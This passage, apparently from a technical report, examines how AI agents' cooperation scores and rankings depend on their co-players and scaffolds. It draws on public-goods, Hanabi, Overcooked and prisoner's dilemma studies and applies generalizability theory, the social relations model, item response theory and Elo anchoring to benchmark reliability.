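*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3,950 games. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120 units, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a probability the players know in advance. An equal share of the target is 20 units.

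In 1,000 of the games, one model played with five identical scripted partners. When those partners always gave 0, always gave 2 or always gave 4, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in the model's contributions, for every model except Grok. The level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5 percent. For a player that always made the most profitable choice, risk would have explained half.

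The 69 to 92 percent range describes each model separately. It shows that a model gave different amounts with different co-players, but it doesn't prove that rankings depend on the pool. If all five models had shifted by the same amount from one co-player to the next, their ranking would have stayed the same.

The published contributions allow a rough comparison of the models, which is needed to look for crossings. Five partners who give nothing leave the fund short whatever the model does, and five who always give 4 fill it without the model's help. In both cases, the model's expected earnings can be calculated from its own contributions. The estimates below for partners who give nothing use the average risk of 50 percent and assume that contributions didn't vary with risk, which was nearly true for four of the models.

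| Model | Gave, when partners gave 0 | Earned (estimate) | Gave, when partners gave 4 | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 15.8 | 4.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 4.7 | 32.9 | 7.1 |

Claude earns about 3 units more than Gemini with ungenerous partners and about 4 units less with generous ones, so their order reverses. Claude's lead over GPT-5.6 Luna with ungenerous partners is too small to mean much with 50 games per cell. Qwen and Grok earn less than the other three with both kinds of partner. The choice of partners therefore affects the order of the top three, but not which agents are in the bottom two.

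Another 1,500 games mixed two models in each group. Every model earned more than Grok when they played together, and the other four earned similar amounts. Whether the group reached its target depended heavily on the pairing. Groups of only Gemini players always reached it, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player did so in only 11 of 30 games, because Gemini tends to contribute exactly the equal share and Qwen often gives nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok contribute more than they need to, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen player. This is an agent-by-partner interaction in the strict sense, since neither model's general level of contribution would predict the result. Each model's players sat in a block, however, which partly confounds the mix of models with the order of the seats.

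The study also used the measured payoffs in a simulation in which agents copy higher earners. In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, and the simulation favoured Qwen because agents who give less than others in their group keep more. In a population of 30, agents play in randomly mixed groups, and the simulation favoured Gemini at medium and high risk but still favoured Qwen at low risk. The switch to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight.

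The same payoffs produced two different winners, depending on who met whom. But population size also changes how copying spreads, so the difference isn't purely an effect of the pool. The result did not hold when copying depended only weakly on earnings, or when one of the candidate models was missing.

### Games with a shared score

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The whole team gets one score out of 25. Suppose agent $a$ scores $s_a$ with a copy of itself, agent $b$ scores a higher $s_b$ with a copy of itself, and the mixed pair scores $m$. Then $b$ does better than $a$ when partnered with $a$ if $m>s_a$, and when partnered with $b$ if $s_b>m$. So $b$ does better with both partners exactly when the mixed score lies between the two self-play scores.

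*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a version of Hanabi in which each model had to keep its own notes on what everybody knew. Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 in self-play and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok-3-mini and one to four o4-minis scored between those averages. Earlier agents that learned Hanabi by reinforcement learning reached about 24 in two-player self-play but did far worse with unfamiliar partners. Each was therefore best with its own kind, and the agents' ranking depended on the partner.

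Ramesh and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models. The two models' self-play scores were far apart, so a mixed score could easily fall between them. Two models with nearly equal self-play scores would be a harder test.

A larger table comes from Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents with three groups of trained partners that preferred different jobs. The table shows the mean team rewards in the kitchen layout called Open. BayesBeliefAgent is their own system. BP seems to have been trained by the same method as the partners, which may give it an advantage.

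| Focal agent | Partners who plate and wash | Partners who chop and cook | Partners who fetch ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 1625 | 484 | 792 |
| GAMMA | 1189 | 360 | 692 |
| TALENTS | 1212 | 398 | 1101 |
| Hypothetical Minds | 608 | 369 | 480 |
| ProAgent | 732 | 388 | 549 |
| ProAgent (GPT-5.2) | 629 | 392 | 569 |
| BayesBeliefAgent (GPT-4o) | 1533 | 337 | 1420 |
| BayesBeliefAgent (GPT-5.2) | 1485 | 395 | 1360 |

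Averaged over the partner groups, BayesBeliefAgent beats ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds in every layout, as Goel and colleagues write. But the rank of its GPT-4o version depends on the partner group. It comes first with one group, second with another, and last with the partners who chop and cook.

In 14 of the 28 possible pairs of agents, each agent outscores the other with at least one group of partners in this table. Most of these reversals are probably noise, because each cell covers only 20 episodes, five with each of four partners, and the results vary widely. If the 20 episodes count as independent, only two pairs have gaps of at least two standard errors in both directions. BP leads TALENTS by about 3.7 standard errors with the partners who plate and wash, and trails it by about 3.0 with those who fetch ingredients. The other pair is BP and the GPT-4o version of BayesBeliefAgent,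 where one of the gaps only just qualifies. Four partners per group are also too few to show much about how the result would change with other partners of the same type.

In a second layout, Ring, the better agent changes with the partners in only four of the 28 pairs of agents, and the evidence isn't convincing for any of the four. BP, GAMMA and TALENTS, which don't use a language model to plan, beat all five language-model agents there with every group of partners. In a third layout, almost every agent scored so close to zero that their ranking means little.

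### Scripted opponents and copies of the same model

Testers like scripted co-players because they are cheap to run and behave the same way every time. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared them with real models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model played Tit for Tat, a random player, Always Cooperate and Always Defect, and then a copy of itself. The researchers also rewrote the description of the model's character, keeping the character's strategy the same, and measured how much the cooperation rate changed.

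Against the scripted opponents, the new wording changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points. In games between two copies of GPT-5.2, cooperation fell 75 points, from 98 percent to 23 percent. The effect was also larger in self-play for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 46 and 29 points. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the effect was 9 points smaller in self-play.

Part of the reason may be that in self-play both players get the new wording and react to each other, so the change affects both the row and the column of the table. The comparison can't show whether the two wordings would swap ranks from one scripted opponent to another, because it averages the size of the changes and not their direction. It does show that the prompt is part of the agent being tested. A developer who rewords the prompt after certification has in effect submitted a new agent, and tests against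 scripted opponents may not reveal how different it is.

### Where crossing is common and where it is rare

Agents' rankings change with the co-player most often in repeated dilemmas, where the same habit can raise an agent's score with one co-player and sharply lower it with another. For example, retaliation protects Tit for Tat against some programs but leads to long runs of mutual retaliation with others. Rankings also change among agents that learned private conventions in self-play, even in games where players share a score, because each agent coordinates best with agents that learned the same conventions.

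Rows cross less often when one agent is much better at the task, as in the Ring kitchen. Among agents of similar strength, the rows in a small table will usually cross somewhere, but 20 episodes per cell are too few to distinguish most of those crossings from chance.

Agents' average scores can be stable even when their ranking often changes from one co-player to another. The leading prisoner's dilemma strategies stayed at the top across thousands of randomly drawn fields because each field was usually large and came from the same library. In a pool of four or five bots, a single kingmaker can decide the result. The language-model experiments are still much closer in size to that small pool than to the library of 195 strategies.

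## Reliability: whether the score would hold with other co-players

A cross-play table shows how agents did with the co-players in it. Claim 2 is about co-players outside it, so a tester has to estimate how much of the difference between agents would remain with other co-players of the same kind. Psychometricians treat this as a matter of reliability. Their oldest method gives one figure for all the error in a score, which is ambiguous when the score depends on co-players. A later method separates error due to the choice of co-players from error due to luck in individual games.

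### True scores, errors and longer tests

Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as the sum of the true score $T$ and an error $E$ that averages out to zero over repetitions. If errors are also unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up, and reliability is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Nobody can observe a true score, but a tester can estimate the ratio by measuring the same test-takers twice. Two tests are parallel forms if every test-taker has the same true score on both, and the errors are independent and equally variable. The two sets of results then correlate only because of the true scores, so their correlation equals the reliability. In a retest, the same test serves as its own parallel form. People remember the questions, but a tester can usually wipe an AI agent's memory between sessions, which makes agents easier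 to retest.

Coefficient alpha needs only one sitting. The tester divides the test into $k$ parts and compares the variance of each part, $\sigma_i^2$, with the variance of the total:

$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

If the same test-takers do well on every part, the total varies much more than the parts would suggest, and alpha is close to 1. If the parts are unrelated, alpha is close to 0. The Spearman–Brown formula then predicts the reliability of a test $k$ times as long:

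$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.5, for example, raises it to 0.67.

For a cooperation score, a "longer" test could mean more games with the same co-players or the same number of games with each of a larger set of co-players. Likewise, the parts in coefficient alpha could be batches of games or individual co-players. The formulas work either way, but the result depends on which interpretation is used.

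Reliability also depends on which agents are tested, because $\sigma_T^2$ is the spread of true scores among them. A test that easily separates strong agents from weak ones may be useless for ranking the strong ones. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found this in benchmarks where language models grade the answers. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 percent of the variance in scores on three of the four question sets.

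### A different definition of reliability

The 2014 framework for social intelligence tests has its own definition. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo start from the test error, the average squared gap between a test result $\hat\Upsilon$ and the full value $\Upsilon$:

$$TE=\text{Mean}\big((\hat\Upsilon-\Upsilon)^2\big)$$

Reliability is then any decreasing function of this error, such as $e^{-TE}$. The error consists of squared bias and variance. Bias means the tester is drawing the wrong mix of games, seats or co-players, or stopping matches at the wrong length. High variance suggests too few episodes.

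This definition covers a fault that a variance ratio can miss. If a pool of co-players inflates every agent's score by the same amount, all the scores are wrong but their order and spread are unchanged, so classical reliability stays high while the test error rises. The test error also makes sense for a single agent, but it doesn't compare the error with the differences between agents. A test that measures every agent to within 0.01 gets a reliability close to 1 even if the agents differ by only 0.001. The value of $e^{-TE}$ also depends on the units, which is one reason to fix the range of rewards in advance, as the paper does.

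Its main advantage here is that $\Upsilon$ already contains the class of co-players and their weights. The classical true score doesn't, because it is an average over repetitions and the theory doesn't define a repetition. In the three-strategy example, Always Defect's true score could be 2.47 or 2.20, depending on how common Tit for Tat is in the universe of co-players, so there is no single true score to estimate until someone specifies that universe.

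(In practice $\Upsilon$ is rarely known. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest estimating it from a large sample and comparing a shorter test with that, but for the games they examine they settle for a qualitative judgement.)

### Separating the sources of error

Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard textbook. A "facet" is any condition of the test that could have been different, such as the examiner, the question or, here, the co-player. The tester must state which facets may vary from one repetition to the next. The agent's average score over all the permitted conditions, called the universe score, replaces the true score.

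Suppose every agent $a$ plays $n_g$ games with every one of $n_c$ co-players, and the tester drew the co-players at random from the universe. The result of game $g$ between agent $a$ and co-player $c$ is a sum of five terms:

$$X_{acg}=\mu+\alpha_a+\gamma_c+(\alpha\gamma)_{ac}+\varepsilon_{acg}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ is how much better than average the agent does in general, and $\gamma_c$ is how generous the co-player is to agents in general. The interaction $(\alpha\gamma)_{ac}$ is the effect specific to this pairing, and $\varepsilon_{acg}$ is the luck of a single game. The last four terms average zero and have variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_c^2$, $\sigma_{ac}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$.

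An agent's cooperation score is its average over all $n_c n_g$ games. Averaging leaves $\alpha_a$ alone, because it is the same in every game. It divides the interaction variance by $n_c$, since each co-player contributes one interaction however many games the pair plays, and it divides the variance from luck by the total number of games. The co-players' general generosity drops out of any comparison between agents, because every agent met the same ones. What remains is the generalizability coefficient:

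$$E\rho^2=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{ac}^2}{n_c}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_c\,n_g}}$$

This is the expected correlation, roughly, between the scores from this test and those from another test with $n_c$ new co-players.

For a claim about the named pool, the co-players stay the same from one repetition to the next. An agent that happens to suit them will suit them again, so the interaction counts as a real difference between agents and moves into the numerator:

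$$\rho_{\text{named}}=\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{ac}^2/n_c}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{ac}^2/n_c+\sigma_e^2/(n_c\,n_g)}$$

The denominator is the same in both formulas. The only difference is whether the interaction counts as signal or as error.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the same step with simulated data. Three language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs with one model and one wording agreed closely, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. When runs with a different model and wording also counted as repetitions, the coefficient for a single run was 0.74. Averaging scores over all three models and four wordings raised it to 0.93 if the models were treated as a sample of language models in general, and to 0.98 if they were treated as the only graders of interest.

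### Four co-players or forty

Suppose a cooperation score runs from 0 to 1, with a variance of 0.010 for agents, 0.020 for co-players, 0.030 for the interaction between them and 0.100 for the luck of a single game. Agents' general ability then has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the effect of the particular pairing varies more.

The tester has four co-players and runs 100 games with each. The interaction contributes $0.030/4=0.0075$ to the variance of the averages, and luck contributes $0.100/400=0.00025$. For the named pool, reliability is

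$$\frac{0.010+0.0075}{0.010+0.0075+0.00025}=0.986,$$

while for four new co-players it is

$$\frac{0.010}{0.010+0.0075+0.00025}=0.563.$$

Playing more games with the same four co-players barely helps. Even an unlimited number would remove only the 0.00025 term, so the coefficient for new co-players cannot rise above $0.010/0.0175=0.571$. Spreading the 400 games over more co-players would raise it much more.

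| Co-players | Games with each | Reliability for the named pool | Reliability for new co-players | Ceiling with unlimited games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.994 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.986 | 0.563 | 0.571 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.979 | 0.825 | 0.842 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.977 | 0.909 | 0.930 |

Across the designs in the table, reliability across co-players falls as agreement between reruns rises, so a tester who judged designs only by rerun agreement would choose the worst one.

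The Spearman–Brown formula gives both figures for the four-player pool. A test of 100 games with one co-player has a reliability of $0.010/(0.010+0.030+0.001)=0.244$ for new co-players, and lengthening it fourfold by adding co-players raises this to 0.563. A test of one game with each of the same four co-players has a reliability of 0.412 for the named pool, and lengthening it 100-fold by adding games raises this to 0.986.

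For a target coefficient $R$, the number of co-players must exceed

$$\frac{R}{1-R}\times\frac{\sigma_{ac}^2}{\sigma_a^2},$$

even with unlimited games. In this example, a coefficient of 0.8 needs more than 12 co-players and 0.9 needs more than 27. These have to be separate draws from the universe. Forty versions of four bots, differing only in how they phrase an offer, would give results much closer to the second row of the table than to the last.

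The calculation also assumes a fully crossed table, in which every agent meets the same four co-players. If each agent met its own random set of four instead, the variance between co-players would count as error, which would add $0.020/4$ to the denominator and reduce the coefficient from 0.563 to 0.440.

Halving the spread of the agents' general abilities, so that their variance is 0.0025, lowers the coefficient with 16 co-players from 0.825 to 0.54, even though the test is the same. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can detect, which doesn't depend on the spread of the systems tested. For two agents on the same test, it is about $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$, where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance. With four co-players, two agents' scores have to differ by 0.24 to support a claim about new co-players, but by only 0.04 to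 support a claim about those same four. With 40 co-players, the difference needed for a claim about new ones falls to 0.09.

Under the 2014 definition, a test with four random co-players and 100 games with each has an expected test error of $(0.020+0.030)/4+0.00025=0.01275$, so its reliability, $e^{-TE}$, is 0.987. The same test has a reliability of 0.563 under the other definition. The 2014 figure is close to 1 because squared errors are always small on a scale from 0 to 1.

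### Estimating the variances from a table

The usual estimate of $\sigma_a^2$ from data takes the variance of the agents' averages and subtracts the part that interaction and luck alone would produce. Even if the agents had no general differences, their averages would vary, because some agents would happen to suit the co-players in the pool.

In the three-strategy example, Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat average 2.00, 2.47 and 2.30. The variance of these averages is 0.056. Subtracting the row and column effects from the payoff table leaves an interaction with an estimated variance of 1.161. Averaging over three co-players divides this by three, so the expected variance of the averages from interaction alone is 0.387. The estimate of the agents' variance is therefore $0.056-0.387=-0.331$.

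A variance cannot be negative, so analysts conventionally replace a negative estimate with zero. The estimated generalizability coefficient is then also zero, even though every cell gives the same result when repeated and the reliability for the named pool is 1.

A table with three rows and three columns is far too small to support a finding about the strategies. The same three programs also serve as both agents and co-players, so the diagonal is self-play. An estimate of zero doesn't mean that no agent is better than any other, since Tit for Tat earns at least as much as Always Cooperate with every co-player in the table. The negative estimate mainly shows how easily differences between pairings can obscure differences between agents.

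The same calculation gives a less extreme result on a somewhat larger table. For the eight Overcooked agents in the layout called Open, the coefficient is about 0.66 for three new groups of partners. The calculation treats the three groups as a random sample, although the researchers chose them because the groups preferred different jobs.

Small samples make all such estimates imprecise. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance in how strictly the three language models graded was 0.077, with a 95 percent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. If a test includes only three or four agents, its estimates of how much agents vary, and therefore of its own reliability, will be similarly imprecise, however many games the agents play. Testers should therefore report an interval with the reliability coefficient.

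Each repetition of a game also has to produce new responses. When Anand first asked language models to grade the same answers several times, the service that handled the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8 percent of cases, so the graders appeared perfectly consistent. The same fault in a cooperation test would make the chance variation between repeated games look like zero, and only a log of response identifiers might reveal it.

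### Models and their scaffolds

The best large-scale evidence on this comes from tests that varied the software a model runs in, not the other players. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. A language model usually acts as an agent through a "scaffold", software that tracks its progress, gives it tools and turns its output into actions. The paper estimated how reliably benchmarks rank complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, and how reliably they rank the models alone.

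Nine of the benchmarks came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public platform with 29,923 recorded attempts by 54 models using 13 scaffolds. (The study counts the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.) The other 13 came from the Harbor Index, a collection with too few tasks per benchmark for separate estimates, so the study analysed those 13 together.

The researchers modelled the log-odds that an attempt succeeded as a sum of effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. They used Bayesian estimation because many combinations of model and scaffold were missing. The formula for ranking models has the same form as the one for agents and co-players, with scaffolds in place of co-players and tasks in place of games. The table gives the estimates for the nine leaderboard benchmarks.

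| Benchmark | Type of task | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| AssistantBench | Time-consuming web searches | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
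| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software bugs | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analysing scientific data | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

All nine benchmarks rank complete systems reliably, with coefficients between 0.935 and 0.994, but the coefficients for ranking models range from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the model coefficients by at most 0.097, because new tasks don't average out the advantage a model gets from a scaffold that happens to suit it.

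Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree between two scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95 percent interval for the lower figure is wide, from 0.004 to 0.577, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. USACO is an extreme case, with 14 combinations of model and scaffold for 13 models. Hardly any model ran with both scaffolds, so the benchmark's model coefficient of 0.375 depends heavily on the statistical assumptions.

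Two further qualifications apply to the whole table. The coefficients describe differences in log-odds and don't translate directly into the stability of percentages on a leaderboard. They also belong to the models that were tested. If today's leading models are very similar, a benchmark can have a low coefficient without being badly made. (The study found even lower reliability for the scores themselves than for rankings, which matters for a pass mark.)

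Spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75, so variety helped here as it does in the invented example. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, and the study estimated that 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach a coefficient of about 0.71 for $8,144.

The resulting model estimates also agreed better with four outside benchmarks than plain averages did. The mean rank agreement was 0.79 for the estimates and 0.46 for the averages, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the benchmarks shared only six or seven models with the leaderboard, and no single difference was statistically conclusive.

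### From scaffolds to co-players

Applying these results to co-players is an analogy. The same mathematics applies, since in both cases the tester wants to generalise over something that interacts with the agent. But Hardy and colleagues didn't vary the co-players, so their results don't show how large that interaction would be. Their closest case is τ-bench Airline, where a second language model plays the customer. The analysis has no separate term for the customer, so the coefficient of 0.944 for systems can't show whether the ranking would hold with customers played by another model or by people.

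Scaffolds and co-players also differ in who controls them. A developer can sell a model and scaffold as a single product that stays together, so the high coefficients for complete systems can still apply after the sale. The buyer of a negotiating agent usually can't choose whom it negotiates with. Co-players, unlike scaffolds, can also adapt to the agent or try to exploit it. Their interaction effects could well be larger than those of scaffolds, particularly in repeated dilemmas, but that has to be measured.

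The judges in Anand's study provide another comparison. The study collected 350,000 judgments of 42 systems and found that adding questions couldn't make up for having too few judges. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the ceiling on reliability with one judge was 0.600 when the universe of judges included all nine in the study, and 0.798 when it included only the six current-generation ones. The three left out were a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider.

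Including or excluding weak or outdated co-players can also make the same test look much better or worse. A universe of recent, competent negotiators may give a higher coefficient than one that also contains erratic bots, but the certificate then covers only the narrower universe. The scoring method can matter just as much. When the judges compared two answers directly instead of grading each on a scale, the ceiling rose to 0.986, but an answer then won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first.

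Some cooperation tests have a literal judge. In the Concordia Contest, a language model assigned the returns, so a different judge could have changed the scores even with the same agents and co-players. The judge should therefore be a separate facet.

### When agents are one another's co-players

The formula for agents and co-players assumes that they are two separate samples. In many tournaments there is only one sample, because every entrant is both an agent under test and a co-player for the rest. The errors in the table are then not independent, because one game produces results for two of the agents being compared.

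Suppose two agents play a game in which luck gives each agent's payoff a variance of 0.1. If luck affects the two payoffs independently, the difference between them has a variance of 0.2. If the agents share a single reward, luck changes both payoffs equally and the difference has no variance. If the game is zero-sum, one agent loses whatever the other gains by luck, and the difference has a variance of 0.4. An analysis that assumes independent errors therefore overestimates the error in the difference when rewards are shared and underestimates it when they are opposed.

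Psychologists have the same problem when members of a group rate or interact with one another. David Kenny and Lawrence La Voie described a solution in 1984, the social relations model. Applied to games, it writes the payoff of agent $i$ with agent $j$ as

$$X_{ij}=\mu+a_i+p_j+r_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

The actor effect $a_i$ is how much agent $i$ tends to earn, and the partner effect $p_j$ is how much others tend to earn when they play with $j$. The relationship effect $r_{ij}$ is specific to $i$'s play with $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The model allows correlation between an agent's actor and partner effects, and between $r_{ij}$ and $r_{ji}$, the two sides of the same pairing.

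In the three-strategy example, agents that earn more leave their co-players with less. Always Defect has the highest average payoff (2.47) and leaves its co-players with the lowest (0.63). Always Cooperate has the lowest (2.00) and leaves its co-players with the highest (3.67). Tit for Tat is in the middle on both. Within a pairing, the two payoffs can be unequal or equal. Always Defect gets 5 against Always Cooperate, which gets 0, but Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat both get 3 when they meet. The correlations have to be estimated for each set of games and agents. If the players share one reward, $X_{ij}$ and $X_{ji}$ are identical and the data can't distinguish an agent that does well from one that helps others do well.

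A round robin without self-play also gives each agent a different pool. Each meets everyone except itself, so a stingy agent never faces its own stinginess. In the three-strategy example, leaving out self-play raises Always Defect's average to 3.20 and lowers Tit for Tat's to 1.95. The gap grows from 0.17 to 1.25, partly because Always Defect no longer meets a defector and Tit for Tat still does. The usual social relations model estimates correct for the missing self-pairings by using each agent's partner effect as well as its own payoffs. They need at least four agents to separate relationships from the other effects, and many more to do it precisely.

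Testers can avoid most of these difficulties by grading agents with a separate set of co-players that are not seeking certification. If the entrants must serve as each other's co-players, any check on how the result depends on them should remove an entrant's row and column together. Removing only the column would keep the agent in the ranking but drop its effect on the other agents' scores.

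## Whether item response models can remove the co-players from the score

Even a highly reliable score depends on the pool of co-players used to produce it. Claim 3 is the stronger claim that an agent has a level of cooperative ability that would come out the same whichever co-players the tester used. Educational testers have long had a similar problem, because no two exams are equally hard, and they solved much of it with item response theory. That theory gives the best reason to think claim 3 could be true of some agents.

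### Separating ability from difficulty

A pupil who scores 60 percent on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 80 percent on an easy exam. The percentage mixes the pupil's knowledge with the difficulty of the questions. An item response model gives each test-taker an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty, and derives the chance of success from the gap between them. In a cooperation test the item is a co-player, and success could mean reaching a deal. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

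$$P(a\text{ succeeds with }c)=\frac{e^{\theta_a-\delta_c}}{1+e^{\theta_a-\delta_c}}$$

In the Rasch model, the log-odds that agent $a$ succeeds with co-player $c$ are $\theta_a-\delta_c$, where $\theta_a$ is the agent's ability and $\delta_c$ is the co-player's difficulty. If agents $a$ and $b$ meet the same co-player, subtracting their log-odds cancels its difficulty and leaves $\theta_a-\theta_b$. The gap between the agents is therefore the same with every co-player, which is the strongest form of invariance.

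Suppose agent A has an ability of 0 and agent B an ability of 1. One co-player is easy to deal with, at $-1$, and the other is hard, at $+1$. The model gives these success rates:

| Agent | Easy co-player | Hard co-player |
|---|---|---|
| A (ability 0) | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| B (ability 1) | 0.881 | 0.500 |

If A meets only the easy co-player and B only the hard one, their raw scores are 0.731 and 0.500, so the weaker agent looks better. The model corrects this by adding the co-player's difficulty to the log-odds of each agent's success rate. A's log-odds are 1 and its co-player's difficulty is $-1$, so its ability is 0. B's log-odds are 0 and its co-player's difficulty is 1, so its ability is 1.

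The correction requires the co-players' difficulties, which can't be estimated from A's and B's games alone. Some other agent has to play both co-players. If it succeeds 82 percent of the time with the easy one and 38 percent with the hard one, the log-odds of success differ by 2, so the hard co-player is 2 units harder. With 100 games in each pairing, the standard error of that difference is about 0.33, a third of the gap between A and B.

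Hamilton and colleagues also give a derivation by David Andrich in which the co-players' difficulties cancel out. When both agents play the same co-player and exactly one of them succeeds, that agent is B in 73.1 percent of cases, whether they play the easy co-player or the hard one.

This is a strong argument for a trait that doesn't depend on the pool of co-players. But when every agent has played every co-player equally often, the Rasch model ranks the agents exactly as their raw averages do, because it estimates each agent's ability only from its total number of successes. Fitting the model to a fully crossed table therefore can't correct a bad ranking. It adds a prediction that other pools would produce the same ranking, and that prediction may be false.

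The more flexible two-parameter model multiplies $\theta_a-\delta_c$ by a discrimination $a_c$, which sets how sharply co-player $c$ separates strong agents from weak ones. The gap between two agents can then vary across co-players, but if every discrimination is positive, the same agent stays ahead with all of them. For payoffs other than success or failure, *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (2023) uses a continuous version of the Rasch model in which an agent's total reward depends only on ability minus difficulty.

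Item response models can also shorten a test. A co-player that every agent beats, or that none can deal with, adds little information, so a tester can choose the next co-player based on the agent's results so far. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that about ten questions chosen this way could replace several whole safety benchmarks, at 1 to 3 percent of the cost.

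### Elo ratings and shared anchors

When agents play one another, the result of a match is relative to the other participants, as Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, points out, and rating systems such as Elo try to make those results comparable. Elo rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Rasch model with an opponent as the item. The opponent's difficulty is its own strength:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i-\theta_j}}{1+e^{\theta_i-\theta_j}}$$

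Elo ratings rescale this scale linearly. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that rates artifacts built by language models, converts a strength $\theta$ into a rating of $1000+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\theta$. One unit of strength is about 174 points, and a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. After each game, the usual Elo update changes a player's rating by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and predicted results. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) derives the same kind of update as a small step towards the ratings that make the observed results most probable.

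Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 100 to everyone's rating leaves the predictions unchanged. Testers set the zero point by convention. *ArtifactArena* sets the average rating to 1000. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which had language models play chess against one another, set the lowest-rated model to 0. A rating of 1000 can therefore mean different strengths in different pools.

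Co-players that appear in both pools, called anchors, can let the tester convert strengths from one scale to the other. Suppose anchors X and Y have strengths of $-0.6$ and 0.4 in the first pool, and 0.1 and 1.1 in the second. Both are 0.7 higher in the second pool, so the tester subtracts 0.7 from every strength there. An agent with a strength of 1.5 in the second pool has 0.8 on the first pool's scale, and ranks below an agent with 1.2 in the first.

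With at least two anchors, we can check the link. If Y had come out at 0.1 in the second pool, the shift would be −0.7 based on X and +0.3 based on Y. The same agent would then be at either 0.8 or 1.8, so the choice of anchor would determine whether it ranked below or above the agent at 1.2. Averaging the two shifts would hide the change in the anchors' relative difficulty.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also anchored their chess ratings to an outside scale by matching the models against the chess program Stockfish at several skill levels. They warn that the conversion is less reliable outside the range those levels cover. Cooperation tests have no equivalent program whose strength testers can adjust and that others have already rated. Turnover among language models adds to the problem, because testers can no longer run a retired model to link its scores to those of other models.

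*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) recommends keeping the estimated item parameters from one edition of a competition to the next, and re-estimating them when the agents have changed a lot. For co-players, that means archiving working copies of the anchors as well as their ratings.

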